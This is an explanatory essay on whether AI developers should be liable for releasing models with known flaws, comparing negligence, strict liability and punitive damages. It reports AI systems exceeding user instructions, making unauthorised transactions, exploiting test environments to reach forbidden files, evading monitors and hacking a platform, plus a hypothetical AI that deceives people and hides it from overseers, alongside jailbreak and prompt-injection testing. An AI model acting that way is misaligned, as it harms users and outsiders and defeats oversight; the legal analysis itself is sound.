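# Should AI Companies Be Liable for Releasing Models with Known Flaws?

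## What a known flaw is and what liability means

Companies that build large AI models test them before release and nearly always find weaknesses. They fix some and release the model with others still in it. Lawyers and policymakers disagree about whether the developer should pay if one of those weaknesses later leads to harm, and whether the law should have allowed the release at all. American law already obliges AI developers, like everyone else, to take reasonable care, but *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) noted that there was little if any case law on companies that make general-purpose models.

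A known flaw is a specific weakness in a model or its safeguards that the developer had found or been told about before release. Safeguards are measures to stop dangerous outputs or actions, such as training the model to refuse, monitoring its use, and running classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers. Release means making the model available to the public, either as a service on the company's computers or as open weights, which are parameters that anyone can download, run and alter.

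A known flaw has to be specific, such as a particular prompt that a tester has written down and that gets past a model's safeguards. Such prompts are called jailbreaks. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, both accept that probably no model can resist every jailbreak, but that general expectation is not a known flaw. A known flaw is also a named flaw if it is described well enough for other people to identify it, record it and test for it.

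### How a developer finds out, and what it can do

Companies do much of the searching for flaws themselves. Before releasing its GPT-5.6 models in July 2026, OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of graphics-chip time on automated searches for universal jailbreaks, which work on most harmful requests in an area such as cyberattacks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the models, gives results for the best one. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks in a hacking benchmark, compared with 83.6% without the jailbreak, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's hacking ability. With the safeguards running, the attack succeeded 10% of the time at first and 0% after further work on the safeguards.

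Developers also hire outsiders to attack their models, a practice called red-teaming. Four private firms tested GPT-5.6 for more than a month. Unlike a real attacker, they could read the reasoning of the system that monitors conversations and immediately see how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. OpenAI reported that it had mitigated all their findings before launch. Before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it ran a bug bounty, a programme that rewards outsiders for finding faults. More than 1,000 hours of testing produced no universal jailbreak, according to a company statement quoted by ITPro. The model may still have had one that Anthropic did not know about.

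Companies also learn of flaws from government evaluators. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-5.6 in several rounds and found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every one, often within hours. OpenAI worked to reproduce and close the jailbreaks AISI had reported, but AISI expected more testing to turn up similar ones. The definition of a known flaw fits this case awkwardly because it covers the reported jailbreaks but not the undiscovered ones that AISI had told OpenAI to expect.

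Such testing has depended largely on the developer's consent. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes voluntary agreements with the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic let AISI test Mythos 5 but did not give it access to the later Mythos 5.1 before release. A company's knowledge of a model's flaws at launch therefore depends partly on which outside testers it allowed to examine the model.

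Finally, a flaw in one model is a clue to flaws in the next. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that before releasing the model in September 2026, the company tried old jailbreaks on it and found no material loss of resistance. When the company searched for new techniques, it found more jailbreaks that got the model to help write exploits (code that takes advantage of a software weakness), and it added mitigations for those.

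A developer that has found a flaw can fix it, restrict access to the model, delay the launch, warn people, or release the model anyway. Fixing a flaw usually has drawbacks. Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which led to the model's temporary withdrawal. In response, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

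Companies often combine restricted access with delayed release. OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request. It planned to release Astra generally but at first limit its most advanced cybersecurity functions to a group of testers. Anthropic initially judged that no existing safeguards were good enough for its Mythos-class model and gave access to only a handful of organisations. It released a public version with stronger safeguards less than three months later, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

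Companies mostly give warnings in published safety reports. Anthropic disclosed that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than its recent models, and that an outside tester had seen it exploit a weakness in its test environment to read files it was not supposed to reach. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the day Astra launched, reported that the model could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers instructed it to. Such warnings may help a business decide whether to use a model, but they do little for a stranger the model harms, who probably never read them.

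### Three kinds of flaw

Jailbreaks are the most familiar kind of known flaw, and they vary in seriousness. Anthropic, which is drafting a severity score with other companies, divides them into minor jailbreaks, which unlock only requests that its classifiers block as a precaution; narrow harmful ones, which unlock a particular dangerous behaviour; and universal ones. It classed the technique in the Amazon report as minor because several weaker models could find the same software vulnerabilities. A known flaw can therefore add almost nothing to what an attacker could already do.

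Security flaws are different because the user need not be trying to misuse anything. The main example is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or message, and an AI agent (a model that acts through tools such as a browser or an email account) reads and follows them. The agent's own user may lose money or data as a result. In OpenAI's tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of such attacks, up from 96.23% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The security firm Gray Swan used a different set of 1,810 attacks, allowed up to 15 attempts per scenario, and estimated that attackers would succeed 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% against Sol. OpenAI averaged over single attempts, while Gray Swan measured whether any of the 15 succeeded, which probably explains part of the gap between their results for Astra. OpenAI knew both results when it launched the model.

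An alignment failure is harmful behaviour that comes from the model itself and that its developer did not intend, such as deceiving users or exceeding instructions. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6, it disclosed that the models went beyond what the user intended more often than GPT-5.5 had, though still rarely. In later office-work tests that OpenAI deliberately made tricky, Sol carried out unauthorised transactions at a rate of 7.4% under the default settings and Astra at 4.3%. As in these tests, a developer often knows about an alignment failure as a rate of bad behaviour measured across many situations, whereas a jailbreak is a trick that someone can reproduce and block.

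In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over an alignment failure in which the company's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state's attorney general calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and blames poor security practices, according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). The complaint alleges that OpenAI officials admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). These are allegations, and the state is suing under a law against unfair and unlawful business practices, so the case may not fully settle what a developer owes to the people its model injures.

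An important legal difference between these flaws is whose actions come between the model's release and the harm. A jailbreak usually involves a user who means to do harm, while prompt injection involves an outsider who hijacks an innocent user's agent. In an alignment failure, there may be nobody who meant any harm.

### Liability, and how it differs from regulation

Civil liability is legal responsibility that an injured party can enforce in a civil court, usually by winning money, called damages. Most of the relevant rules belong to tort law, the part of civil law that deals with wrongful injury. Tort law starts from a duty of care, the legal obligation to take reasonable care not to cause foreseeable harm to others. A company owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, as van der Merwe and colleagues explain, even if they have no contract with it.

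Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The person suing must show that the company owed a duty, that it breached that duty, and that the breach caused a loss. Courts decide what reasonable care required by looking at earlier cases, expert opinion and industry customs, and they often treat the breach of a safety statute as powerful evidence of carelessness. A known flaw helps the person suing, because a company can hardly call a harm unforeseeable if its own testers had described how it would happen. But knowledge alone does not amount to negligence, because releasing a model may not be careless if the company has no reasonable way to remove the flaw.

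Under strict liability, a defendant is liable for the harm it causes, however careful it was. Courts traditionally apply this rule to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas or keeping wild animals. The person suing must still show that the activity caused the injury, but what the company knew and what it did about it are largely irrelevant.

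Product-defect liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a product less safe than the law requires. van der Merwe and colleagues regard this liability, often called strict, as a mixture in which some tests resemble negligence and the balance varies between American states. American courts have not settled whether software on its own is a "product". A European Union directive due to take effect in December 2026 will make it easier to claim compensation for harm from defective commercial AI software, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*.

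All of these liability rules apply after someone has suffered harm, whereas regulation sets requirements in advance. A legislature or an agency can demand certain tests, or require a licence before a company develops or releases a model. The strictest version would resemble the approval of prescription drugs, which *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) contrasts with liability. A regulator can also fine a company for breaking a rule even if nobody has been hurt, but a negligence claim needs a victim. Unless a legislature has decided otherwise, American courts usually treat complying with regulations as necessary but not sufficient to avoid liability.

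The demand that companies answer for flaws they knew about "before deployment" has two readings. It can mean that a company pays later for harm caused by a flaw it knew about at release. The company's knowledge is then evidence in a lawsuit, and without harm there is no lawsuit. Or it can mean that a company may not release a model while it knows of the flaw. Strictly speaking, that is regulation, even when people call it liability, and it applies whether or not anyone would have been harmed. Someone can consistently support either one and reject the other.

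### The launch example

An invented case makes the rules easier to compare. All of its figures are made up.

Two weeks before launch, a company finds a jailbreak in its new model. Fixing it would cost $8 million, including the cost of the delay and of the harmless requests that the tightened safeguards would wrongly refuse. Launching without the fix carries a 3% chance of $1 billion in harm to outsiders, people who neither use the model nor have a contract with the company. The fix would lower that chance to 1%.

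On average, launching without the fix would cause $30 million of harm (3% of $1 billion), and launching with it would cause $10 million. The company would spend $8 million to reduce other people's expected losses by $20 million. A 1% chance of the same disaster would remain, so the fix would not make the model safe.

No real developer could state such odds to the percentage point, but the size of the harm is more realistic. One of the scenarios OpenAI used to plan Astra's safeguards was an intrusion into international financial systems with multibillion-dollar consequences. The victims in the example are outsiders because outsiders are the hardest to protect by other means. Harmed users can take their business elsewhere, as Weil points out, but outsiders have no such leverage over the company.

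In this example, the company's costs depend on which reading of "before deployment" the law adopts. If the law only makes the company pay for harm afterwards, launching without the fix leaves it owing nothing in 97 launches out of 100 and possibly facing claims for $1 billion in the other three. If the law forbids release until the company has fixed the jailbreak, it spends the $8 million every time.

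There are five main positions on what the law should do:

- Under negligence law, the company pays for the harm if a reasonable company would have fixed the jailbreak before launch.
- Under strict liability, the company pays for harm that its model causes, whether or not it applied the fix.
- Under product-defect law, the company pays if the model it released was less safe than the law requires of a product.
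- Under a bar on release, the company may not launch until it has fixed the jailbreak.
- Under limited liability, the law caps what the company can owe or shields it from some claims, perhaps on condition that it met set safety standards.

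## The case for negligence law: a duty not to release a flaw that could reasonably be fixed

One clear advantage of negligence over the other four positions is that it is already the law. Someone hurt by an AI model can sue its developer for carelessness now, without waiting for a legislature to act or for courts to settle whether software is a product. Elizabeth Och, a lawyer at Hogan Lovells, wrote in *Negligence & AI* (2026) that people suing over AI increasingly rely on theories of this kind, and that negligence appeals to them because it is flexible and broadly available.

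Legal scholars have been less keen on negligence, and most of those who write about AI want something stricter. The fullest argument against them is Ketan Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*. Ramakrishnan, who also co-wrote the 2024 article with van der Merwe and Anderljung, wants courts to keep negligence as the basic rule and extend it where it leaves victims without a remedy. In *Untangling AI Liability* (2026), Abraham and Sharkey would let negligence govern only some AI harms and leave others to product law, strict liability or new legislation.

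Even Ramakrishnan does not think lawsuits are enough. In 2024 he wrote that detailed safety regulation might be premature, but he now considers regulation urgent because highly dangerous capabilities have begun to emerge. He defends negligence as the liability rule that should apply until regulation arrives and back it up afterwards.

Roughly, a negligence rule would make a developer pay for the harm caused by a known flaw if it could reasonably have fixed the flaw before release and didn't. A developer that had no reasonable fix would be liable only if it was unreasonable to release the model at all.

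### What knowledge of a flaw changes

Duty is usually the easiest part of a negligence claim to establish, but courts do sometimes rule that a defendant owed none, especially when the defendant is accused of making someone else's wrongdoing possible. Car dealers, for example, have no duty to check that their customers hold a driving licence. Ramakrishnan thinks courts may need similar limits for AI. A model that teaches programming very well will teach some people who use the skill to steal, and he doubts that its developer should pay for every theft.

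Such a ruling is harder to get when the developer knew about the flaw. In *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), New York's highest court allowed a claim against an investment bank whose employee had defrauded an outsider. American courts rarely require anyone to protect strangers from purely financial loss, and a dissenting judge objected on that ground. The majority emphasised that the bank knew, or should have known from the employee's past behaviour, that he might commit fraud. Ramakrishnan compares the bank to a developer whose tests have shown that its model can be deceptive.

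A company can also know about a dangerous user. OpenAI disclosed that it had noticed worrying behaviour by one user and suspended her account in June 2025. In response, Anat Lior proposed in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (2026) that AI firms have a duty to protect or warn. The title refers to a 1970s California case about a therapist whose patient had threatened to kill someone.

Courts then judge breach by an objective standard. A developer has to do what a reasonably prudent AI developer would do, as Bryan Choi explains in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024). It can't plead ignorance of a common technique, but it doesn't have to adopt cutting-edge research that few others use. Actual knowledge can raise this standard. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, courts should consider what a defendant knew beyond what most people know. If a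 company's testers found an obscure jailbreak, the company can't defend itself by showing that an ordinary developer would have missed it.

AI's unpredictability, a common worry in applying negligence law, is also much less of a problem when the developer knows about the flaw. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) cites the law professor Ryan Calo, who argued in 2015 that the emergent behaviour of robots challenges legal rules built on foreseeability. That is a serious problem for undiscovered flaws, but not for one in the developer's own test report. Even for undiscovered flaws, Choi thinks foreseeability only requires that the developer could have foreseen the general nature of the harm, not exactly how it came about.

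A developer that knew of the flaw may also have to pay more if it loses. Courts can add punitive damages on top of compensation when a defendant consciously disregarded a known and substantial risk. They also tend to accept weaker proof of causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong.

### The Hand formula

The best-known test of whether a precaution was reasonable comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk, and the court had to decide whether its owner was partly to blame for leaving it unattended. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the answer depended on the burden of the precaution (B), the probability of an accident without it (P) and the size of the loss (L). Failing to take the precaution is negligent if B is less than P × L.

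Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so the useful comparison is between the cost of the precaution and the harm it is expected to prevent. In the launch example, the fix costs $8 million and prevents $20 million of expected harm, so launching without it is a breach. (Setting the cost against the full $30 million of expected harm would be a mistake, because the fix leaves $10 million of that in place.)

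The result depends on the estimates, because the fix is worth its cost only if it lowers the risk by more than 0.8 percentage points. If the engineers had honestly believed that it would only cut the risk from 3% to 2.5%, rather than to 1%, it would have prevented just $5 million of expected harm, and the company would not have been negligent to leave it out, even though it knew about the jailbreak. Even if the fix would cut the risk to 1%, it is not worth $8 million if the disaster would cost less than $400 million. Jurors would seldom see figures this neat. The two sides would argue about test results, internal emails and what the fix would have done to the product.

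If the company applies the fix and the disaster happens anyway, it will probably owe nothing. Outsiders then bear the remaining $10 million of expected harm. Supporters of strict liability regard this as the main defect of negligence. Defenders of negligence accept it so that useful but risky activities can go ahead.

### Why fault should matter

The burden in Hand's formula includes other people's losses as well as the company's. Part of the $8 million in the launch example is the loss to users whose harmless requests the tightened safeguards would refuse. Ramakrishnan's most important argument for negligence is that a developer of a general-purpose model gives others a lot of value it can't charge for, so if it must pay for all the harm while collecting only some of the benefit, it will hold back too much.

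Ramakrishnan gives the example of a model that answers questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. If the developer must pay whenever someone uses an answer to harm themselves, it will make the model refuse far more often than is good for everyone else who asks. If it must pay only when its policy on such questions was unjustified, its interest is closer to the public's. Weil has suggested subsidizing developers for AI's wider benefits instead. But a general subsidy would leave the developer with the same reason to refuse any particular risky request, and Ramakrishnan doubts that a legislature could design one precise enough to fix that.

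Negligence also covers more situations than product law, because the duty applies to conduct, whether or not there is a sale. It applies if thieves steal a badly protected model, if a developer publishes open weights with no commercial motive, or if a model causes damage while the company is using it internally. The attack on Hugging Face came from agents in an OpenAI evaluation, so a rule limited to products sold to the public might well not have covered it.

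A less obvious argument concerns disasters that would bankrupt the developer. Ramakrishnan imagines a company with $5 billion in assets whose model could cause $200 billion of harm. It can choose between three safety programmes:

| Safety programme | Cost | Remaining risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% |

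Under strict liability, the company can't lose more than its $5 billion. Moving from the basic programme to the advanced one would cost an extra $40 million but reduce its expected losses by only $25 million, so it has no financial reason to upgrade. Under negligence, the advanced programme might free it from liability altogether. The same $40 million would then save it $50 million in expected losses, which would make the upgrade worthwhile.

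Ramakrishnan says that negligence also gives the company a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive programme, but on his figures the incentive is too small. Hand's formula clearly requires that programme, since it would prevent $1.8 billion more in expected harm than the basic one for an extra $190 million. But the company's expected losses under the basic programme are only $50 million, so if courts accepted nothing less than the comprehensive programme, the company would do better financially to stay with the basic one and risk bankruptcy. Negligence improves on strict liability here only if courts accept a middling level of care.

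### Custom, and the case of the missing radios

Courts generally treat a failure to follow an industry's safety standards and customs as strong evidence of negligence, according to van der Merwe and colleagues. If the other leading developers all fix reproducible universal jailbreaks before release, a company that leaves one in will find it hard to argue that it took reasonable care. Failure to meet a published minimum standard, such as the one from the research organisation FAR.AI, could be similar evidence.

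Developers might cite custom as a defence, arguing that everyone releases models with known jailbreaks. Hand rejected a similar argument in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs had lost the coal barges they were towing in a storm off New Jersey. Their crews had no working radio receivers, so they missed weather reports that would have led them to take shelter. Most tug companies didn't supply radios, but Hand still held the tugs' owner liable. He reasoned that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a useful device, and that some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

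Choi applies the same principle to AI, arguing that following industry standards isn't enough if the entire industry takes too little care. In the launch example, the company could not escape liability just by proving that its competitors would have launched too. It could still show the jury its competitors' practices as evidence of what is reasonable.

The tug case is a limited precedent, though. Radios were cheap, they worked, and anyone could buy one, so Hand criticised the industry for ignoring them. His criticism applies to a developer that skips an $8 million fix it already has, but not to one that has looked for a fix and found nothing that works.

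Courts could also choose a more lenient standard. They generally judge doctors by customary care, so a doctor is liable only for departing from established practice, which can include the practice of a respectable minority school of thought. Choi thinks this standard is arguably a better fit for AI while methods are changing so quickly, although he would still hold developers liable for obviously unacceptable practices. Under this standard, *The T.J. Hooper* would lose most of its force. If launching with known jailbreaks were an accepted practice, the company in the launch example could win despite failing Hand's test.

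Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* points out that lawyers have struggled to bring negligence claims over ordinary software because the standard of care for developers is hard to define. The standard may be no easier to define for AI. Choi notes that America's National Institute of Standards and Technology lists broad principles such as safety and fairness in its risk framework, but admits that there is no consensus on how to measure them.

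Negligence is easier to judge when the company knew about the flaw. The jury only has to decide whether a careful company with the same test report two weeks before launch would have made a particular fix, rather than how a careful company builds an AI model. That question is much closer to the ones courts already answer about brakes and staircases.

### Weil's objection

Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability, thinks negligence would let developers off too easily. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he imagines that OpenAI does all the standard training, red-teaming and evaluation before releasing a model, and that someone jailbreaks it and uses it to run a huge internet scam. He thinks OpenAI would probably not be liable, even if its engineers knew the safeguards would probably fail.

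His reason is that courts look for specific lapses. If he runs someone over in his SUV, the court will ask whether he was drunk, speeding or texting, not whether he needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. He likewise expects courts to ask whether the developer took the usual precautions, not whether it should have released such a poorly understood system.

Weil doesn't say whether the engineers in his example could have done anything about the weakness. If they could, the objection is not very convincing. The victims can name the precaution the company skipped and its cost, so the omission is a specific lapse, like texting while driving. Running the standard tests is a poor defence when the complaint is about what the company did with the results.

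The rule can also work when the company isn't certain to lose. In the launch example, if victims always won and recovered in full, launching without the fix would cost the company $30 million in damages on average. If the fix would protect it from liability, the $8 million is worth spending as long as victims would win a little over a quarter of the time. The company would do better to leave the jailbreak in only if Weil's prediction were right in at least about three cases out of four.

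Weil's objection is much stronger if the engineers had no fix. The only precaution left would then be to withhold the model, and he doubts that courts will require that. In a 2026 manuscript, he argues that some failures come from behaviour that "current science cannot predict or prevent", which leaves no reasonable precaution for a court to identify.

Ramakrishnan replies that courts sometimes treat the decision to release something as careless. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a drug company's duty of care can require anything from giving warnings to keeping a drug off the market. A company breaches that duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He adds that drivers don't have to justify each trip because society accepts the ordinary risks of driving, but it has not accepted the release of AI systems that might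 do serious and unpredictable damage. Jurors are also unlikely to distinguish between carrying out an activity carelessly and choosing to do it at all. Under California's standard instructions, they consider what a reasonably careful person would have done.

A court could therefore find a release negligent, but it doesn't follow that many courts will. The "too harmful for anyone" test is hard to meet, and a general-purpose model with one bad jailbreak is still useful to millions of people. Ramakrishnan accepts that courts sometimes dismiss such claims before they reach a jury. He is most confident about cases where a model steals or encourages a child to commit suicide. He leaves open how far the developer's duty should go when a criminal has misused the model, as in Weil's example.

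He also reports no case in which a developer argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers instead say they took reasonable precautions. For example, the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, allege that ChatGPT encouraged him, and OpenAI answered that it had tested the model thoroughly before release and that the model had passed. This kind of defence counts against Weil's manuscript, but it fits his earlier prediction rather well, since standard testing is the defence he expects to succeed.

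The early lawsuits suggest how victims might overcome that defence. The Raine complaint alleges that OpenAI cut months of planned safety testing to one week so it could launch a day before Google, and that its chief executive overruled staff who wanted more time. Having to prove fault gives lawyers a reason to look for such evidence, and Ramakrishnan counts the resulting publicity as a benefit of negligence law, though he also worries that the threat of lawsuits discourages companies from testing. It is uncertain whether juries will be persuaded. The first major chatbot case, against Character.AI, survived a motion to dismiss in 2025, but the parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

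### Ramakrishnan's two reforms

Negligence law mainly protects people from physical injury and property damage, and gives much less protection against purely financial or emotional harm. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), accountants carelessly prepared an audit report, a lender relied on it and lost money, and New York's highest court refused to hold the accountants liable for negligence. By the same logic, if a developer carelessly releases an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer, the customer may have no negligence claim against the developer. The customer can't sue the agent either, because it is not a legal person, and Ramakrishnan calls this gap in the law a remedial black hole.

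His first reform would widen developers' duty, requiring them to take reasonable care not to release models that do things which would be crimes or intentional torts (deliberate civil wrongs, such as fraud) if a human did them. He rejects a general duty to avoid causing emotional or financial harm because it would go much too far. For example, some users were distraught when OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model, and he doesn't think they should be able to sue.

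He gives several reasons for courts to take this step. Many developers have promised governments that they will guard against such behaviour, and those promises may have reduced the pressure for regulation. Courts have created new duties before when the law lagged behind ordinary moral views, as with invasions of privacy. A developer also has a closer connection to its model's misconduct than an employer has to an employee's, because it made the model.

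The reform would matter most for known alignment failures. If an unauthorised transaction of the kind OpenAI measured in its tests caused an outsider only financial loss, existing law might give that person no claim, however much OpenAI knew. Under the wider duty, that person could use the test results as evidence that OpenAI had released the model without taking enough care.

The new duty would do less for the victims of jailbreaks. Much of the $1 billion loss in the launch example could be purely financial, say if the attack disrupted banks and their customers lost business. The company might owe those customers nothing, even though it failed Hand's test. Ramakrishnan designed the duty for models that misbehave, and he opposes a general duty not to enable other people's fraud. It is unclear whether his duty would cover a jailbroken agent that carries out a criminal's instructions.

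The second reform deals with proof. Even when a model has behaved very badly, the victim normally needs evidence of what the developer did wrong, which takes time, money and expert witnesses. Good experts may be hard to find, because many of the people who understand these systems used to work for the leading developers and may still own shares in them, or depend on them for access to models.

If a model clearly malfunctioned, Ramakrishnan would send the case to the jury and let it infer from the malfunction alone that the developer was careless. Courts already use a similar rule, called *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), for accidents that don't usually happen without negligence. A stronger version of the reform would require the developer to prove that it had taken reasonable care. Under either version, the developer could still win by showing this, which is not a defence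 under strict liability.

Courts would need to decide what counts as a malfunction. Ramakrishnan suggests that it could be behaviour that would be a serious crime or intentional tort if a human did it, that violates people's clear expectations of safety, or that goes against the developer's specific intentions. A chatbot that urges a user to commit suicide would qualify under any of these definitions. A jailbroken model is a less certain case. It might qualify under the last definition, because the developer intended it to refuse, but a jury might decide that it had not malfunctioned, any more than a lock does when a skilled burglar picks it.

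This rule would partly answer Weil's argument. A developer that had done the standard tests could no longer hope to have the case dismissed because the victim couldn't identify a missing precaution. It would have to persuade a jury that the tests were reasonable care, so victims could demand larger settlements. But a jury might still accept that defence.

Judges would have to adopt both reforms state by state. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that a tort case can take years or even decades to reach a final judgment, and that most claims settle first and so create no precedent. They expect states to differ over misuse of AI, as they have over gun manufacturers' liability for mass shootings. A developer launching a model next month would therefore have to guess which version of the duty will apply.

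## The case for strict liability: developers pay however careful they were

Under strict liability, a developer would not have to guess how much care a court will demand. It would pay for the harm its model caused, whatever precautions it had taken. In the launch example, the two rules lead to these average costs for the company, if victims always sue, win and collect in full:

| | Negligence | Strict liability |
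|---|---|---|
| Launch without the fix | $30 million in damages | $30 million in damages |
| Launch with the fix | $8 million for the fix | $8 million for the fix, $10 million in damages |

Both rules make the fix worthwhile, but $10 million of expected harm remains after it. Outsiders bear that harm under negligence, and the developer bears it under strict liability.

That $10 million could change whether the company launches. Suppose it expects to earn $15 million from the model. Under negligence it would fix the jailbreak, launch and make $7 million. Under strict liability it would lose $3 million on average, so it would do better to drop the launch or wait until it can make the model safer.

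The company would also have a reason to keep looking for safety improvements. Each tenth of a percentage point it takes off the remaining risk would save it $1 million, even if no court would have thought of the method. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil argued that this incentive matters a great deal for AI because nobody knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe. Negligence law requires well-established safety practices, which may not be enough.

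The two rules differ most when a known flaw has no fix worth making. If the $8 million fix would only lower the risk from 3% to 2.5%, a careful company could skip it, and under negligence outsiders would bear the $30 million. The fix wouldn't be worth making under strict liability either, but the company would bear the $30 million for as long as it kept the model on the market.

### Weil's proposal

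Weil wants to add advanced AI to the short list of activities that already carry strict liability. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when people take reasonable care, and if it is not in common use. Weil thinks creating powerful systems nobody fully understands should qualify. Renee Henson reached a similar conclusion in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* (2024), partly because AI's creators admit they don't know what their technology can do.

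In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil called this a fairly modest extension of the law, but thought courts were unlikely to treat any software development as abnormally dangerous unless they came to see AI's risks differently. Ramakrishnan adds that courts have generally refused to apply the rule to sellers of dangerous things, such as guns, because the danger comes from how buyers use them. He also expects dangerous AI capabilities to spread, which would make it harder to argue that developing such models is uncommon. A statute could overcome these obstacles, and Weil favours legislation anyway because companies would then know the rule before anyone was hurt.

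Weil's second proposal concerns disasters too large for anyone to pay for. If a model killed a million people, the damages would bankrupt its developer, and after a worse catastrophe there might be no courts left to award them. Weil would use punitive damages to charge developers for such risks earlier, when a model does less harm but in a way that suggests it could easily have done much more.

He imagines an AI system running a clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them into taking part, and hides this from its human overseers. The drug does $100,000 of harm to each of 100 participants. A jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, so each of the 100 participants would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of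 the $100,000.

Weil gives the general formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

S is the punitive award to one victim. N is the expected harm from disasters too large to compensate, which is $2 billion here. CP is the victim's ordinary compensation, and CT is the total compensable harm the developer could expect to cause. In the clinical trial, CP ÷ CT is 1/100.

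EP measures how much the precautions that prevent this victim's kind of injury also reduce the risk of catastrophe. If precautions that halve the victim's expected harm also halve the risk of catastrophe, EP is 1. If they reduce that risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2. EA is the average of this measure across all the compensable harms. The trial participants all suffered the same kind of injury, so EP ÷ EA is 1 and the formula awards each of them $20 million. More generally, it awards more to victims whose injuries are closely connected to the larger danger. It also keeps a developer from reducing its total punitive bill by preventing only some of the small incidents while leaving the risk of catastrophe unchanged, although the developer would owe no punitive damages if it prevented all of them.

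The $2 billion total is the right charge only if a case like this one was certain to occur. If the chance was just one in ten when the developer deployed the system, it would have expected to pay $200 million for creating a $2 billion risk. The formula corrects for this if applied strictly, because the *expected* compensable harm (CT) would be $1 million and each victim would receive $200 million. But Weil also suggests estimating CT from the harm the system has actually done, which would undo the correction.

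A developer can't pay unlimited punitive damages either, and Weil accepts this limit. He calculates that if there are 1,000 of these "warning shots" for every uninsurable catastrophe, punitive damages can deal with harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. He told AXRP that insurance policies tend to top out at around $10 billion, which would put the ceiling at $10 trillion. With only ten warning shots per catastrophe, the ceiling would be $100 billion.

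This use of punitive damages faces greater legal obstacles than strict liability itself. Courts now award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Constitution's guarantee of due process limits how far they can exceed ordinary damages. In the clinical trial, the punitive damages are 200 times the ordinary damages. The scholars Polinsky and Shavell argued decades ago that punitive damages should make up for the occasions when a wrongdoer escapes paying, but courts did not adopt the idea. Weil doubts that they will adopt his proposal, though a legislature could remove the malice requirement.

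Juries would also have to estimate the risk of a catastrophe that never happened. Weil replies that their estimates can be rough as long as they don't consistently err in one direction. He points out that regulators have to estimate the same risks when they write safety rules, before a failure has revealed anything about the system.

### Narrower versions

Several proposals would apply strict liability only to certain kinds of harm. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) is a model bill for American states, which the institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced technology, published in July. It would declare the development and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous by law, so judges would not have to decide the question. It applies to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ calculations in a training run, and only if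 a model causes one of these catastrophic harms:

- the death of at least 100 people
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of property damage within twelve months

Deaths and injuries can occur in a single event or accumulate over twelve months across all of one developer's models. Under that wording, 100 separate deaths linked to a company's chatbots might qualify.

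Whether the bill covers the launch example depends on these definitions. A loss of exactly $1 billion falls just short of the property damage threshold, and business lost by a bank's customers is not property damage anyway. But if the attack seriously disrupted the banking system, it could count as disruption of critical infrastructure, which has no minimum cost. Victims of smaller harms could still sue for negligence, because the bill leaves existing claims in place.

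The bill makes liability joint and several. If one company trains the original model and another substantially retrains it, victims can collect the whole amount from either, provided both are frontier developers whose work contributed to the harm. The company that pays can then recover a share from the other. The bill exempts businesses that only use or resell the model, along with cloud providers, universities and ordinary users. It also cancels contracts that require customers to cover a developer's liability.

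For five years, a developer that publishes a model's weights would be responsible for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes, including those involving modified versions of the model. The drafting is a little puzzling, because the bill's general rule also covers open models but has no time limit or foreseeability requirement. A court would have to decide whether the five-year clause narrows the general rule.

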